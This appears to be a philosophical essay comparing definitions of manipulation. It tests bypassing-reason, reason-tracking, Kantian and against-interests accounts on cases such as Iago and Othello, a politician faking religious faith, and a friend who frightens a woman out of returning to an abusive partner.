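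Susser and colleagues seem to be right about cases where noticing the trick makes it fail. The lender who saw through the false promise and paid out of fondness was the target of a failed attempt at manipulation. The hard cases are those where the target notices the influence and it still works. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting who doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows precisely why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. Her knowledge hasn't enabled her to discount the adverts, although the reply assumes it would.

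### Influence by something other than reasons

Another looser version of the strict account lets the target deliberate, and even notice the influence, but requires that something other than a reason affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this idea with the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

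One of Gorin's medical cases fits this well. Ms Jackson is ninety, has at most six months to live, and wants an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. She believes that nothing that might improve her health is futile. Her doctor, Dr Rasmussin, has already decided not to provide the treatment but doesn't want to upset her by saying so. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, but he tells her that 10 per cent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. Both statements are true and give the same information, so the wording changes her mind.

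But innocent influences also bypass reason. A smoker who has known the statistics for years may finally quit because of a graphic picture on a packet, which gives him no new information. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is doubtful that such pictures are manipulative. The entry makes a similar point about dressing up for an interview, since the interviewer learns almost nothing from one good suit about what the candidate is like from day to day.

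Klenk adds two more examples. A tourist who asks a local when the last bus leaves will normally believe the answer with little conscious reasoning, provided the local seems trustworthy, but the local hasn't manipulated anyone. Similarly, someone who has to guess which of two foreign cities is larger may use a rule of thumb and pick the one he has heard of. Klenk points out that relying on recognition is rational when it correlates with what a person wants to know, and a quiz host who prompts someone to use this rule need not be manipulating him. Both examples show that people can respond well to reasons without consciously deliberating, so "non-rational" should not mean "unconscious", though they don't refute every version of the account.

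An account based on non-rational influence seems not to count Jones as a manipulator, because his Bible quotations are evidence, though misleading, and the voters treat them as evidence. Yet it appears to count the job candidate who wears a suit as one. Intuitively, it should do the reverse. The likely reason for this intuition is that interviewers expect candidates to dress up and make allowance for it, so the suit misleads nobody, whereas Jones's voters do not expect him to fake his faith.

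One could count dressing up as manipulation but say it is harmless. According to the encyclopedia, this only shifts the problem, because one would then have to explain how harmless manipulation differs from harmful manipulation.

This is a dilemma for anyone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason. If bypassing means that the target doesn't reason at all, the definition covers the imagined cinema advert but not Jones or any of Irving's tactics. If it means that something non-rational affects the target's decision, the definition covers some of those tactics, but also the warning on the cigarette packet and the suit.

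A defender can try to avoid the dilemma by broadening what counts as reason. Smoking is dangerous, so a smoker who is frightened by a picture of a diseased lung is responding correctly to his situation. Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long held that emotional responses, such as anger at an injustice, can be rational. On this view, the picture on the packet gives the smoker a reason in a form he can feel, so it no longer counts as bypassing reason.

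That seems right about the smoker, but it doesn't explain which emotional appeals are manipulative. Some may be manipulative because they produce emotions that don't fit the facts, but that is not the whole explanation. In another of Gorin's cases, officials want to pass a law that will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They use a compliant media to frighten the public and then present the law as a security measure. If there is little to be afraid of, the fear is unfitting, and this may be what makes their campaign manipulative. (Noggle builds an account on unfitting mental states.) But if the threat is serious and the public is exactly as frightened as it should be, the officials could still exploit this fear to pass a law that does nothing about the threat. To explain what is wrong in that case, we have to consider how the fear enters into people's thinking about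 the law, not just whether it fits the facts.

### Deliberation made worse

In *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*, as quoted in the encyclopedia, Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation.

The added condition removes most of the false positives. The picture on the packet probably improves a smoker's deliberation by making him give proper weight to a danger he has been ignoring. Knowing when the bus leaves improves the tourist's deliberation. Dr Rasmussin's choice of words makes Ms Jackson's deliberation worse, because she decides against what she values most. The frightened citizens also deliberate worse, because they assume the law will make them safer. Jones is harder to classify, because he surely makes his voters' deliberation worse but fits the account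 only if giving people false evidence is a non-rational means.

The account also needs a standard for "worse", and Gorin distinguishes two. On the narrow standard, a person reasons well if their reasoning serves the beliefs, values and preferences they already have. By this standard, nothing is wrong with how Jacques deliberates when his cousin James argues him out of his faith, so the account wrongly implies that James does not manipulate him. On the wide standard, a person reasons well only if their reasoning guides them towards what there really is good reason to do. Jacques arguably had no good reason to kill himself, so by this standard he deliberated badly and James exploited that.

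Gorin has two further cases against the wide standard. In the first, someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving her sensible advice and sound arguments until then. But he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. In the second, Candidate Green cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. After winning, she aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so her voters did what they had good reason to do.

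Neither case supports Gorin's argument as well as he needs it to. The friend had a reason to withhold her trust, because a man who spends two months preparing an outrageous lie is a bad person to trust, whether or not he has to go abroad. Gorin says she had none because the lie was never going to reach her. Green's voters would surely have wanted to know what she cared about most. In both cases the target lacks a fact that matters to her, and a defender of Hanna could say that she deliberates worse without it. But if she deliberates worse because the influencer has concealed a relevant fact about himself, Hanna's account is turning back into a hidden-influence account.

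Leaving out a fact doesn't always mislead people, either. Breakey, in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a speaker who persuades someone of a claim she believes is true and well supported, but deliberately withholds accurate information because she fears it will mislead him. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission. For example, an engineer might convince a nervous client that his house is sound without mentioning a harmless crack. The client considers less evidence than he could have, but he ends up with a true belief that he might have rejected out of fear if he had known about the crack. It is hard to say whether the omission makes his deliberation better or worse.

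### Influence that ignores whether the reasons are good

James, Green and the man with the planned lie all choose what to say in the same way. Gorin argues that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they use good reasons whenever those work best. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he therefore proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". He adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality.

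Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if the influencer uses it because it helps the target see what there is reason to think or do. This plausibly explains how James differs from a philosophy lecturer who teaches Jacques the same arguments. If the lecturer discovered a fallacy in one of them, she would withdraw it or point it out, whereas James would keep using the argument for as long as Jacques believed it. Similarly, Jones would presumably have quoted a different book if his voters had admired a different one.

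The proposal also explains why it is hard to identify manipulation from the influence alone. Klenk observes that the words "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a manipulative guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. The same is true of the picture on the cigarette packet. It tracks a reason to quit if officials chose it because it shows what smoking does to lungs, but not if they tested a hundred disturbing pictures and would have printed the most effective one whether or not it had anything to do with smoking. The local who gives the time of the last bus passes the proposal's test, since he would give a different time if the timetable changed.

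The suit remains a problem. Candidates generally dress up because it works, and an unqualified candidate has as much cause to do so as a qualified one. Wearing a suit to an interview therefore seems to deliberately fail to track reasons, and so to count as manipulation. The suit may show that the candidate takes the interview seriously, which is a small reason to hire him, but few candidates dress up to tell the interviewer this. The encyclopedia raises a more general worry about accounts of this kind. There are several notions of a reason, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, and the account is difficult to test until someone specifies which of them manipulation fails to track.

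This last repair also shifts the account's focus from the target's mind, which was the concern of the bypassing test, to the influencer. On Gorin's later view, manipulation can occur even if nothing goes wrong in the target's mind, because the fault lies in the influencer's attitude to the reasons he offers. This view is close to the Kantian complaint that a manipulator has stopped treating the target as someone to convince.

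### What Jones does to his voters

Jones is an easy case on the Kantian readings of "merely as a means". He uses the voters to win office. They can refuse to vote for him, but they can't refuse his actual plan, because they don't know about it. On Kleingeld's reading, he uses them merely as a means because he doesn't make his plan depend on whether they would agree to it. Jongepier and Klenk similarly say that another of Gorin's politicians, who wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting the environment although she doesn't care about it, "uses voters purely instrumentally".

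The combined definition also requires Jones to act against the voters' interests, but Gorin says only that Jones intends them to vote in a way they would be unlikely to if they were better informed. Jones might keep his promises and govern better, by these voters' own standards, than the devout opponent they would otherwise have chosen, or he might betray them. If "interests" means welfare, nobody can tell whether Jones manipulates anyone without knowing what he is likely to do in office. But people who learned that he was faking would hardly need to see his record to call him manipulative.

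If "interests" means what the voters want on reflection, the condition is easier to meet, since most of them would presumably not want to vote for a man who was only pretending to share their faith. But some might decide, after learning the truth, that they care more about his policies than his beliefs. The quotations worked on these voters in the same way as on the others, so it would be strange to say that Jones manipulated only the others. If "interests" means the voters' standing to make up their own minds, Jones damages it in every case, but the condition is then nearly redundant, as it was for the lender.

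Suppose another candidate, Smith, quotes the same verses to the same voters because, like Jones, she has been told by her pollsters that it works, but she believes every word. Her voters reason as Jones's do, but from a true premise, so she doesn't seem to have made their deliberation worse. On Gorin's later view she still manipulates them, because she would have quoted the verses whether she believed them or not. Smith is calculating, but she is a much less clear case of a manipulator than Jones, which suggests that the false belief he gives his voters matters as well as his attitude towards them.

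## Iago and Othello: reasoning turned against the reasoner

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, a general in the service of Venice kills his wife, Desdemona, because his ensign, Iago, has led him to believe that she is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. Iago knows that she isn't. Hardly anyone would deny that Iago manipulates Othello. What he does counts as manipulation under the combined definition, at least at first sight, and under most rational-agency accounts. It does not count under the strict bypassing account, because Othello reasons his way through several scenes. Since the verdict is not in dispute, the case is useful for asking what makes it correct.

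### From a hint to a murder

Iago starts by hinting. When he and Othello come upon Cassio leaving Desdemona, Iago mutters that he doesn't like it, then hesitates to explain. Othello reasons that an honest man who holds back must know something terrible, which is sensible enough if the man is honest. Iago then points out that Desdemona deceived her father when she married Othello. This is true, and is some evidence that she can deceive people. She also keeps pleading with Othello to give Cassio back his post, which Cassio lost for brawling. Othello doesn't know that Iago arranged the brawl and then advised Cassio to ask for her help, so he begins to see her kindness to Cassio as love.

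When Othello demands proof, Iago uses a handkerchief, Othello's first gift to Desdemona. She dropped it, and Iago's wife Emilia gave it to him. He leaves it in Cassio's room, and when Cassio turns up with it, Othello concludes that Desdemona gave it to her lover. As Noggle observes in *Manipulative Actions*, Othello would normally not have thought twice about a stray handkerchief, but Iago's hints have taught him to see it as evidence. Noggle also says that Iago manages all this without lying outright, which isn't quite true of the play. While Iago still has the handkerchief, he claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with it.

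At each step Othello has an apparent reason, one that would be a real reason if his beliefs were true. Iago's reluctance to speak would be ominous if Iago were honest, and the handkerchief would be evidence of an affair if Desdemona had given it to Cassio. Othello's reasoning collapses in the last scene, when Emilia reveals that she found the handkerchief and gave it to Iago.

Othello's false beliefs about Desdemona can't fully explain the murder, because infidelity would not be a good reason to kill her even if she were guilty. He also has to be in a rage, or to think that justice demands her death, and Iago encourages both. When Othello asks for poison, Iago tells him to strangle her in the bed she has dishonoured, and Othello is pleased by the justice of the idea.

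### Levers and ideals

Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator adjusts in another person. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to all and only the true beliefs relevant to it. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings, or further away than they already are.

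Iago does this to Othello in several ways. Othello's belief about the handkerchief is false. His jealousy doesn't fit the facts, because Desdemona is faithful. His rage makes one supposed fact so conspicuous that he ignores everything he knows in her favour. Noggle takes the point about conspicuousness from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who thinks that emotions largely determine which questions people ask. This point lets Noggle explain manipulation that involves no false belief. For example, Jack is arguing with his partner Jill about whose family to visit for the holidays. He reminds her that her employer may soon lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

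On Noggle's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer tries to move the lever. Noggle thinks it is not manipulation to describe starving children vividly so that a listener becomes sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight, although this works on the listener's emotions just as Iago works on Othello's. By the same reasoning, the graphic picture on a cigarette packet is plausibly not manipulative either. A failed attempt still counts as acting manipulatively, so Iago would have acted manipulatively even if Othello had laughed at him.

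Claudia Mills gives a similar account. In a 1995 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes a manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", while knowing they are bad. Her remark about causal levers explains why someone would do this, since a bad reason may move a person better than a good one. Iago shows that he understands this when he decides to plant the handkerchief and remarks that a jealous man will treat a trifle as scripture.

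Noggle objects that Mills's account leaves out manipulators who offer no reasons. His objection seems right about the later scenes, where Iago provokes Othello's rage more than he argues for it. But the two accounts hardly differ on the hints and the handkerchief.

### An honest Iago

An account based on ideals has to specify whose ideals count. Noggle rejects objectively correct ideals because reasonable people disagree about, for example, whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and there may be no fact that settles it. He rejects the target's own ideals because an influencer often can't know what they are, and so couldn't tell whether he was acting manipulatively. Noggle concludes that the ideals that count are those the influencer holds for the target. He supports this by comparing manipulation with lying, since a man who says what he believes to be false is lying even if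 it turns out to be true.

If Iago had found the handkerchief in Cassio's room, sincerely concluded that Desdemona was unfaithful, and told Othello out of loyalty, Othello would have ended up with the same false belief and jealousy. But Iago would have been mistaken rather than manipulative, as Noggle's account implies.

It also gives the right answer in a less innocent version of the case. Suppose Iago is sure of the affair but has no evidence, so he plants the handkerchief, as a corrupt policeman might plant drugs on a dealer he is sure is guilty. Iago thinks he is leading Othello to the truth, but he still manipulates him, because he knows Othello will reach the conclusion through a false belief about how the handkerchief got there.

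The account has a problem when the influencer is wrong about the ideals themselves. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively if he sincerely believes the fear is appropriate, although he may be doing something worse. Noggle says the same about an advertiser who believes in his own non-rational adverts, an example the philosopher Gillian Brock raised as an objection.

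Werner presses the objection with two further characters. A racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly, because he believes that fear and submission are ideal for someone of her group. Egon believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves him. He lies and plays on people's emotions whenever it suits him, but he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. Werner objects that self-centredness should make someone more likely to be a manipulator, not less.

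Werner also argues that the account produces false positives. If the principal slips into helping and respecting the student out of professional habit, he moves her away from what he thinks is her ideal state. This objection is less convincing, because Noggle requires an intention to lead her astray, and the principal isn't being helpful in order to do that.

Hanna prefers objectively correct ideals, which make it easy to condemn Egon. But Werner points out that on this view, one person could manipulate another by encouraging a feeling that they both sincerely thought right, even after careful reflection. Noggle later suggested using the influencer's ideals to judge individuals and objective ones to settle public policy. Werner replies that this would split the concept in two without explaining how the halves are connected.

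A better repair might be to judge the influencer by his own beliefs about the facts, but not by his own standards. The honest Iago is excused because his mistake is about a fact, whether Desdemona is faithful. Egon is wrong about a standard, since he thinks other people's beliefs need only be useful to him. He knows when he is lying, and his peculiar ideas about what is good for his listeners shouldn't excuse him. The same goes for the principal, who knows that he is making it harder for the student to think. This repair doesn't help with emotions whose standards are really in dispute, where some disagreement about what counts as manipulation is probably unavoidable.

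The combined definition easily covers Egon, who uses everyone merely as a means, and does so against their interests whenever that benefits him. But he has the same attitude when he threatens people and when he persuades them with sound arguments. To distinguish his lies from his threats and arguments, we have to consider how each affects the listener's thinking.

### Making use of Othello's judgement

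Noggle describes how Othello's levers are set, while Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, considers what Othello is trying to do with them. People can recognise features of the world as reasons and act on them. When they decide what to do, they aim to do what they have reason to do, ideally for the right reasons. A manipulator intentionally makes them fail at this. He may get them to do what they have reason not to do, or to do what they should for the wrong reason. Renzo's example of the latter is someone who persuades a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy on the sole ground that it will impress the boss.

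The manipulator turns the target's reasoning against him by giving him apparent reasons that don't match the real ones. Usually the manipulator begins with reasons for beliefs and feelings, and relies on the target to work out what to do. Iago gives Othello apparent reasons to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful. That belief gives Othello an apparent reason to be jealous, and he acts on both the belief and the jealousy.

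Renzo points out that hitting someone on the head, or drugging him, also stops him from responding to reasons, but isn't manipulation. The manipulator needs the target's ability to deliberate. Iago's plan depends on Othello being able to draw conclusions from a hint, and would fail with a less perceptive man. The harder Othello tries to get things right, the worse he does. He sensibly demands proof before condemning his wife, and that demand gives Iago a use for the handkerchief.

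The interference must also be intentional. If a maid had accidentally left the handkerchief in Cassio's room, Othello might have drawn the same conclusion, but Renzo says she would not have manipulated him.

Renzo doesn't claim that his account covers everything people call manipulation. He sets aside the brainwashing of child soldiers, which implants new values, and the use of human shields, which gives the enemy a new and real reason not to shoot. He doubts that these are the same kind of thing as deceiving someone about reasons he already has. The account therefore isn't meant to explain the dean's brainwashing of Beth. The café owner who dismantles the drinking fountain is more like the soldiers who use human shields, since he gives the walkers a real reason to buy his water. Iago moves a real handkerchief, but this changes only Othello's belief about whether Desdemona is faithful.

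Sarah Buss raises a difficulty for the idea that manipulation takes away people's ability to decide for themselves, and Renzo illustrates it with three cases. In the first, Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, which Al knows is false. In the second, a trick of the light gives her equally strong evidence, and in the third, Al sincerely believes what he tells her. Bianca reasons equally well in all three cases, and in each she decides to kill Clint. If she is deciding for herself when the light misleads her, it is hard to see why she isn't when Al deceives her.

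Renzo accepts this argument. He says the difference is that Al has wronged Bianca by deliberately misleading her. Al therefore owes her protection from the consequences, and if Clint can defend himself by killing either of them, he ought to choose Al. Whether or not that conclusion is right, the three cases show that examining the target's mind is not enough to identify manipulation, so a rational-agency account also needs a condition on the influencer.

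Renzo says that someone could still use defensive force against Othello to save Desdemona, because trying to kill her would have been wrong even if she had been unfaithful. Iago is to blame for Othello's false belief, but that doesn't excuse Othello for acting on it.

### Where the Kantian idea comes in

Renzo makes the connection with Kant in a 2025 paper, *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length. By practical agency he means roughly the capacity to decide what to do in the light of reasons. The manipulator takes over this capacity, and it is "turned against itself" in order to serve his ends. Renzo calls this a special form of using someone as a means. A surgeon who steals organs uses his victim's body. Iago uses Othello's ability to reason, which is central to what Kant means by the humanity that nobody may treat merely as a means. (Renzo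 extends the argument to benevolent manipulation, where the manipulator still imposes an end on the target.)

The discussion so far concerns why manipulation is wrong. In the NUS Law lecture abstract *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, Renzo proposes identifying manipulation by starting with how autonomous agents should ideally exercise their practical agency.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle had already given a partly Kantian explanation of why manipulation is wrong. On his view, rational agents as such aim to have true beliefs and to act on good reasoning, so thwarting those aims treats someone as less than a person. That may well be true, but it would also apply to keeping Othello permanently drugged. Renzo's explanation is more specific to manipulation because it concerns the use of Othello's capacity to reason, which drugs would disable.

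Renzo's account isn't specific enough, though, if the emphasis falls on use. A mugger also relies on his victim's practical agency, since he needs her to understand the threat, weigh her purse against her life and choose sensibly. Her reasoning serves his ends, just as Othello's serves Iago's. But it doesn't go wrong, because she has an excellent reason to hand over the purse. Othello's reasoning fails by its own standards, as Iago intends. In Renzo's account, then, manipulation differs from coercion because it turns the target's agency against itself, an idea that comes from the rational-agency definitions.

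### Reasons Othello cannot see

The encyclopedia's objection that there are several notions of a reason applies to Renzo's account as well as Gorin's. Desdemona's innocence is a reason for Othello not to kill her, but he has no access to it. If the reasons that matter are objective ones, which depend on the facts whether or not anyone knows them, Othello fails to respond to his reasons. If they are only the reasons he can see, he responds to them rather better, since his evidence does point towards an affair once the handkerchief is in Cassio's possession.

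Cassio's case is even clearer. Iago advises him to ask Desdemona for help, and the advice looks excellent to Cassio, since nobody has more influence with Othello. Iago even congratulates himself in a soliloquy on how honest it is. But he plans to use their conversations as evidence of an affair. Cassio responds very well to the reasons he can see, so an account limited to those reasons would imply that Iago doesn't manipulate him, which is surely wrong. Cassio has a strong reason to stay away from Desdemona, and Iago both created it and hid it from him. Mills's definition also needs this reading to cover Cassio, because nothing in the advice looks like a bad reason to him.

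Renzo in effect takes the objective reading, since he assumes that Bianca has reasons not to harm Clint even though she can't know that he is innocent. This reading seems to imply that luck can keep an attempt at manipulation from counting as manipulation. Suppose the affair is real but Iago doesn't know it, and he plants the handkerchief to support what he thinks is a lie. Othello leaves Desdemona, and suppose her infidelity gives him good reason to. Renzo can still say that Othello does the right thing for the wrong reason, because the planted handkerchief is not evidence of the affair. On Noggle's account, Iago's attempt to lead Othello astray is enough to make his act manipulative.

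Objective reasons don't solve the problem of Egon, however. Renzo requires the influencer to aim at a mismatch between the target's apparent and real reasons. Egon thinks everyone has most reason to do what suits him, so he sees no mismatch. Renzo's account needs the same repair as Noggle's, which is to accept the influencer's view of the facts but not their view of the standards.

### Whether Iago uses the man he destroys

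Iago has some ordinary motives. He resents Othello for promoting Cassio over him, and half suspects that Othello has slept with Emilia. He carries on even after Othello makes him lieutenant midway through the play. By then he has a lie to protect, but he also seems to want Othello's ruin partly for its own sake.

This may be a problem for the combined definition, which requires Iago to use Othello. Someone who poisons an enemy out of pure hatred doesn't obviously use him, because the enemy's death is the whole aim and he contributes nothing to it beyond being the victim. Similarly, Al uses Bianca to destroy Clint but doesn't seem to use Clint.

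Othello is both the man Iago wants to destroy and the instrument of the plan, because Iago needs him to become suspicious, lose his temper and kill his wife. Iago therefore uses him, even though the end is Othello's own ruin. On Kleingeld's reading, Iago uses Othello merely as a means, because he would never make his plan depend on Othello's consent. The plot is also against Othello's interests in every sense. The combined definition therefore survives the objection from malice.

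The phrase "merely as a means" is still an odd description of Iago's attitude. People who treat others as tools typically don't care how those people feel, but Iago cares a great deal about how Othello feels. A Kantian can fairly reply that enjoying Othello's misery is not treating him as an end, which would require giving weight to Othello's own ends. But then "merely as a means" covers both hatred and indifference.

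Iago treats Roderigo much more like a tool. Roderigo is a rich and foolish young man in love with Desdemona. Iago takes his money and jewels on the pretence of winning her for him, gets him to provoke the brawl that costs Cassio his post, and later sends him to kill Cassio. When Roderigo becomes a danger to him, Iago stabs him. He has no particular grudge against Roderigo and describes him in a soliloquy as his purse. He does resent Cassio, but needs him as the supposed lover. (Cassio ends the play as governor of Cyprus, so the against-interests condition fits him only because it also counts likely harm. Iago had meant him to die.)

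To Iago, Roderigo is almost purely an instrument, Othello is mainly an object of hatred, and Cassio is something of both. Yet it seems equally clear that Iago manipulates all three. He leads each man to reason his way to a disastrous decision, either by giving him false premises or by hiding the fact that would have changed his mind.

If Iago had robbed Roderigo at knifepoint, he would have used him just as ruthlessly without manipulating him. It is much harder to imagine Iago turning Othello's reasoning against him without using him, because the plot works only if Othello draws the conclusions himself. So the two accounts agree about Othello. Anyone who deliberately gets a person to reason his way into a mistake is using that person, but there are many ways to use people that leave their reasoning intact. Iago is a manipulator because of what he does to Othello's reasoning, and the Kantian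 account helps explain why that is such a serious wrong.

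## Manipulated for her own good: must the target lose?

Iago harms, or means to harm, everyone he manipulates, so we can't tell from his case whether harm is part of what makes him a manipulator. A better test is a case in which the target benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has made her own decision to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her.

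Suppose Irving plays on Tonya's fears. Her partner has humiliated her for years and taken control of her money, but he has never been violent, and Irving doesn't believe he ever will be. Irving has noticed that news stories about murdered women stay in Tonya's head for days, so whenever she wavers he mentions another one, picked because the victim's life sounds like hers. Within a week the thought of the old flat makes her feel sick, and she stays away. A year later she is much happier and still thinks leaving was right.

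This makes trouble for the combined definition:

1. On the combined definition, A manipulates B only if the influence makes B worse off or is likely to.
2. Irving's influence makes Tonya better off and gets her what she wants on reflection, and it was likely to do both.
3. Irving manipulates Tonya.
4. So the against-interests condition is not necessary for manipulation, at least if "interests" means welfare or what the target wants on reflection.

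Step 3 is a judgement about the case, but a fairly secure one, because Irving gives Tonya a fear that he thinks is out of proportion. She has excellent reasons to stay away, but the fear of murder isn't one of them. If she overheard him explaining how he chose the stories, she might well thank him, but she could also fairly say that he had manipulated her.

Other philosophers use similar cases. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin describes Mildred, who has dementia and probably an infection, and who won't go to hospital however carefully her son Nathaniel explains the danger. She would go if her husband told her to, but he has been dead for years. Nathaniel waits until she mistakes him for his father, then pretends to be him and asks her to go. In Barnhill's *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse asks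 flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. The nurse is the more useful example because her patient can weigh reasons perfectly well, whereas some people may see what Nathaniel does as simply part of caring for someone who no longer can.

### Denying that it is manipulation

A defender of the combined definition can reject step 3 and say that Irving is only helping Tonya keep to her own decision, as a friend might by hiding her car keys. On this view, Irving isn't manipulating Tonya, because she doesn't lose.

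But people usually still call a dubious method by its name when someone uses it kindly. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, mentions police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know that his death was slow and painful. What they tell her is merciful, but it is still a lie. The example doesn't settle whether manipulation must harm its target, since nobody thinks a lie must harm the person who hears it. It does show that a good motive and a good result can excuse an act without changing what kind of act it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Defining Manipulation*, takes the same view of manipulation. He thinks a manipulative act might be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health, and he prefers to define the word first and judge the act afterwards.

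A version of the case with a worse motive also counts against the denial. Suppose the partner's brother tells Tonya the same stories because he wants her half of the flat. She stays away and is better off, as before. Most people would call the brother a manipulator without hesitation, but a defender who excuses Irving because Tonya gains must also excuse the brother.

### What the condition is for

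It is easy to think of cases where someone is manipulated for her own good, so it may seem odd that some definitions require the target to lose. Those who define manipulation this way are mostly interested in something other than a single conversation between friends.

The linguist Teun van Dijk studies how powerful speakers influence the public. In *Discourse and Manipulation* (2006), he says that manipulators get people to believe or do things that serve the manipulators' interests and go against the best interests of the people manipulated. He wants to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and he treats it as an abuse of power. One of his examples is Tony Blair's parliamentary case for invading Iraq. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes used a similar condition to define power itself, saying that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's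 interests. Lukes wanted to describe people whose wants others had shaped so thoroughly that they no longer objected to their position. Such cases involve no open conflict to observe, so he needed a standard other than what people say they want. In the 2005 edition, he conceded that power over people can also serve their interests and that he had actually defined domination.

Definitions in psychology more often mention the influencer's gain. The American Psychological Association's dictionary, for example, describes manipulation as behaviour designed to exploit, control or otherwise influence others to one's own advantage. This fits the brother but not Irving, who gains nothing. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023), Marcello Ienca requires "asymmetry of outcome", meaning that the influence benefits one side at the expense of the other. His other three requirements are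 intention, lack of transparency and violation of autonomy. Asymmetry fits his subject, digital systems that companies use to influence the people whose data they hold.

In each case the condition picks out the manipulation that matters for the purpose at hand, such as criticising governments or regulating companies. Lawmakers have a similar need. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) thinks a general legal ban would risk being vague and too broad, and suggests starting with the most egregious practices, where manipulation amounts to a form of theft. That is a sensible way to decide what to prohibit first, but it presupposes that some manipulation isn't theft, and Irving's seems to be an example. Lukes's concession about power applies here too. A definition that requires the target to lose describes an important kind of manipulation and leaves out the rest.

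### "Typically not in her self-interest"

Barnhill uses a weaker form of the condition. In the published version of the definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulating someone means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest or likely not in her self-interest" in that situation.

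In the draft, Barnhill starts from Noggle's view that manipulation moves a person's psychological levers away from their ideal settings, and compares two invented stories. In one, a father who thinks his daughter should save her money stops her going to Brazil by making her feel terribly guilty about how much her parents will worry. In the other, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and invades Iraq for that reason. Both targets fall short of an ideal, since the daughter feels too much guilt and the fictional Bush far too little. But Barnhill judges that only the father manipulates his target, and that Rove is just giving advice.

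An obvious explanation is that Rove's advice serves Bush's interests, so Barnhill considers requiring that the target fail to act in her best interests. She rejects this because the nurse manipulates her patient into doing what is best for him. She next considers exempting any influence that works by making people more self-interested, and then settles on the word "typically". The second half of the definition comes from a story in which Rove secretly works for the other side. He stirs up Bush's cold dislike of a rival from Princeton. This would normally help Bush compete, but Rove does it because he knows that this time the voters will notice the dislike and be put off.

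Barnhill's condition is weaker than some readers have taken it to be. It requires only that the target fall short of an ideal in a way that is usually bad for people. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes her as requiring that manipulation hurt the target's self-interest. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, objects that her definition excludes influences that benefit the target, such as manipulating someone into buying a car they end up loving. But if the buyer chose the car out of vanity, the case probably meets her condition, even though the buyer loves the car.

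Irving seems to qualify too, since people who act on exaggerated fears usually do worse than people who see their situation clearly. But this depends on how one describes the "way" in which Tonya falls short. Acting on an exaggerated fear is typically against her interests, but being too frightened to go back to someone who mistreats her may typically be good for her, and both descriptions are true of her. The nurse's patient raises the same difficulty, because doing things to please an attractive stranger is often unwise, but taking prescribed medicine to please a nurse usually isn't. Barnhill would need a rule for choosing between the descriptions, and the natural one is to describe only what has gone wrong in the person's thinking and leave out what it leads to. The definition would then give the right answer on the basis of Tonya's reasoning.

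Even with such a rule, "typically" is an odd way to explain the verdict, because what usually happens to other frightened people has little to do with whether Irving manipulates Tonya. If exaggerated fear usually benefited most people, he would still be doing the same thing to her in the same way.

It isn't clear that Barnhill needs the condition, either. She added it to explain why Rove's electoral advice isn't manipulation, but we can explain that without mentioning Bush's interests. Rove tells Bush something that Rove believes is true and that bears directly on an aim Bush already has. Bush's selfishness is deplorable, but Rove hasn't distorted his view of the choice. The father does distort his daughter's view of her choice, by making her feel guilty about one thing when his real objection is to another.

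### Likely harm, and two objections to manipulation

The combined definition counts likely harm as well as actual harm, so it can handle lucky outcomes. A salesman who pushes an unsuitable car on someone has acted against her interests even if she later wins a rally in it. But counting likely harm doesn't help with Irving, who knows Tonya well and has every reason to expect that she will be better off. A defender of the definition could point to longer-term risks, such as Tonya becoming more fearful in general or learning to rely on Irving. These risks are real in many cases but needn't be present here, since her fear might fade within a month, once she has settled into a new flat.

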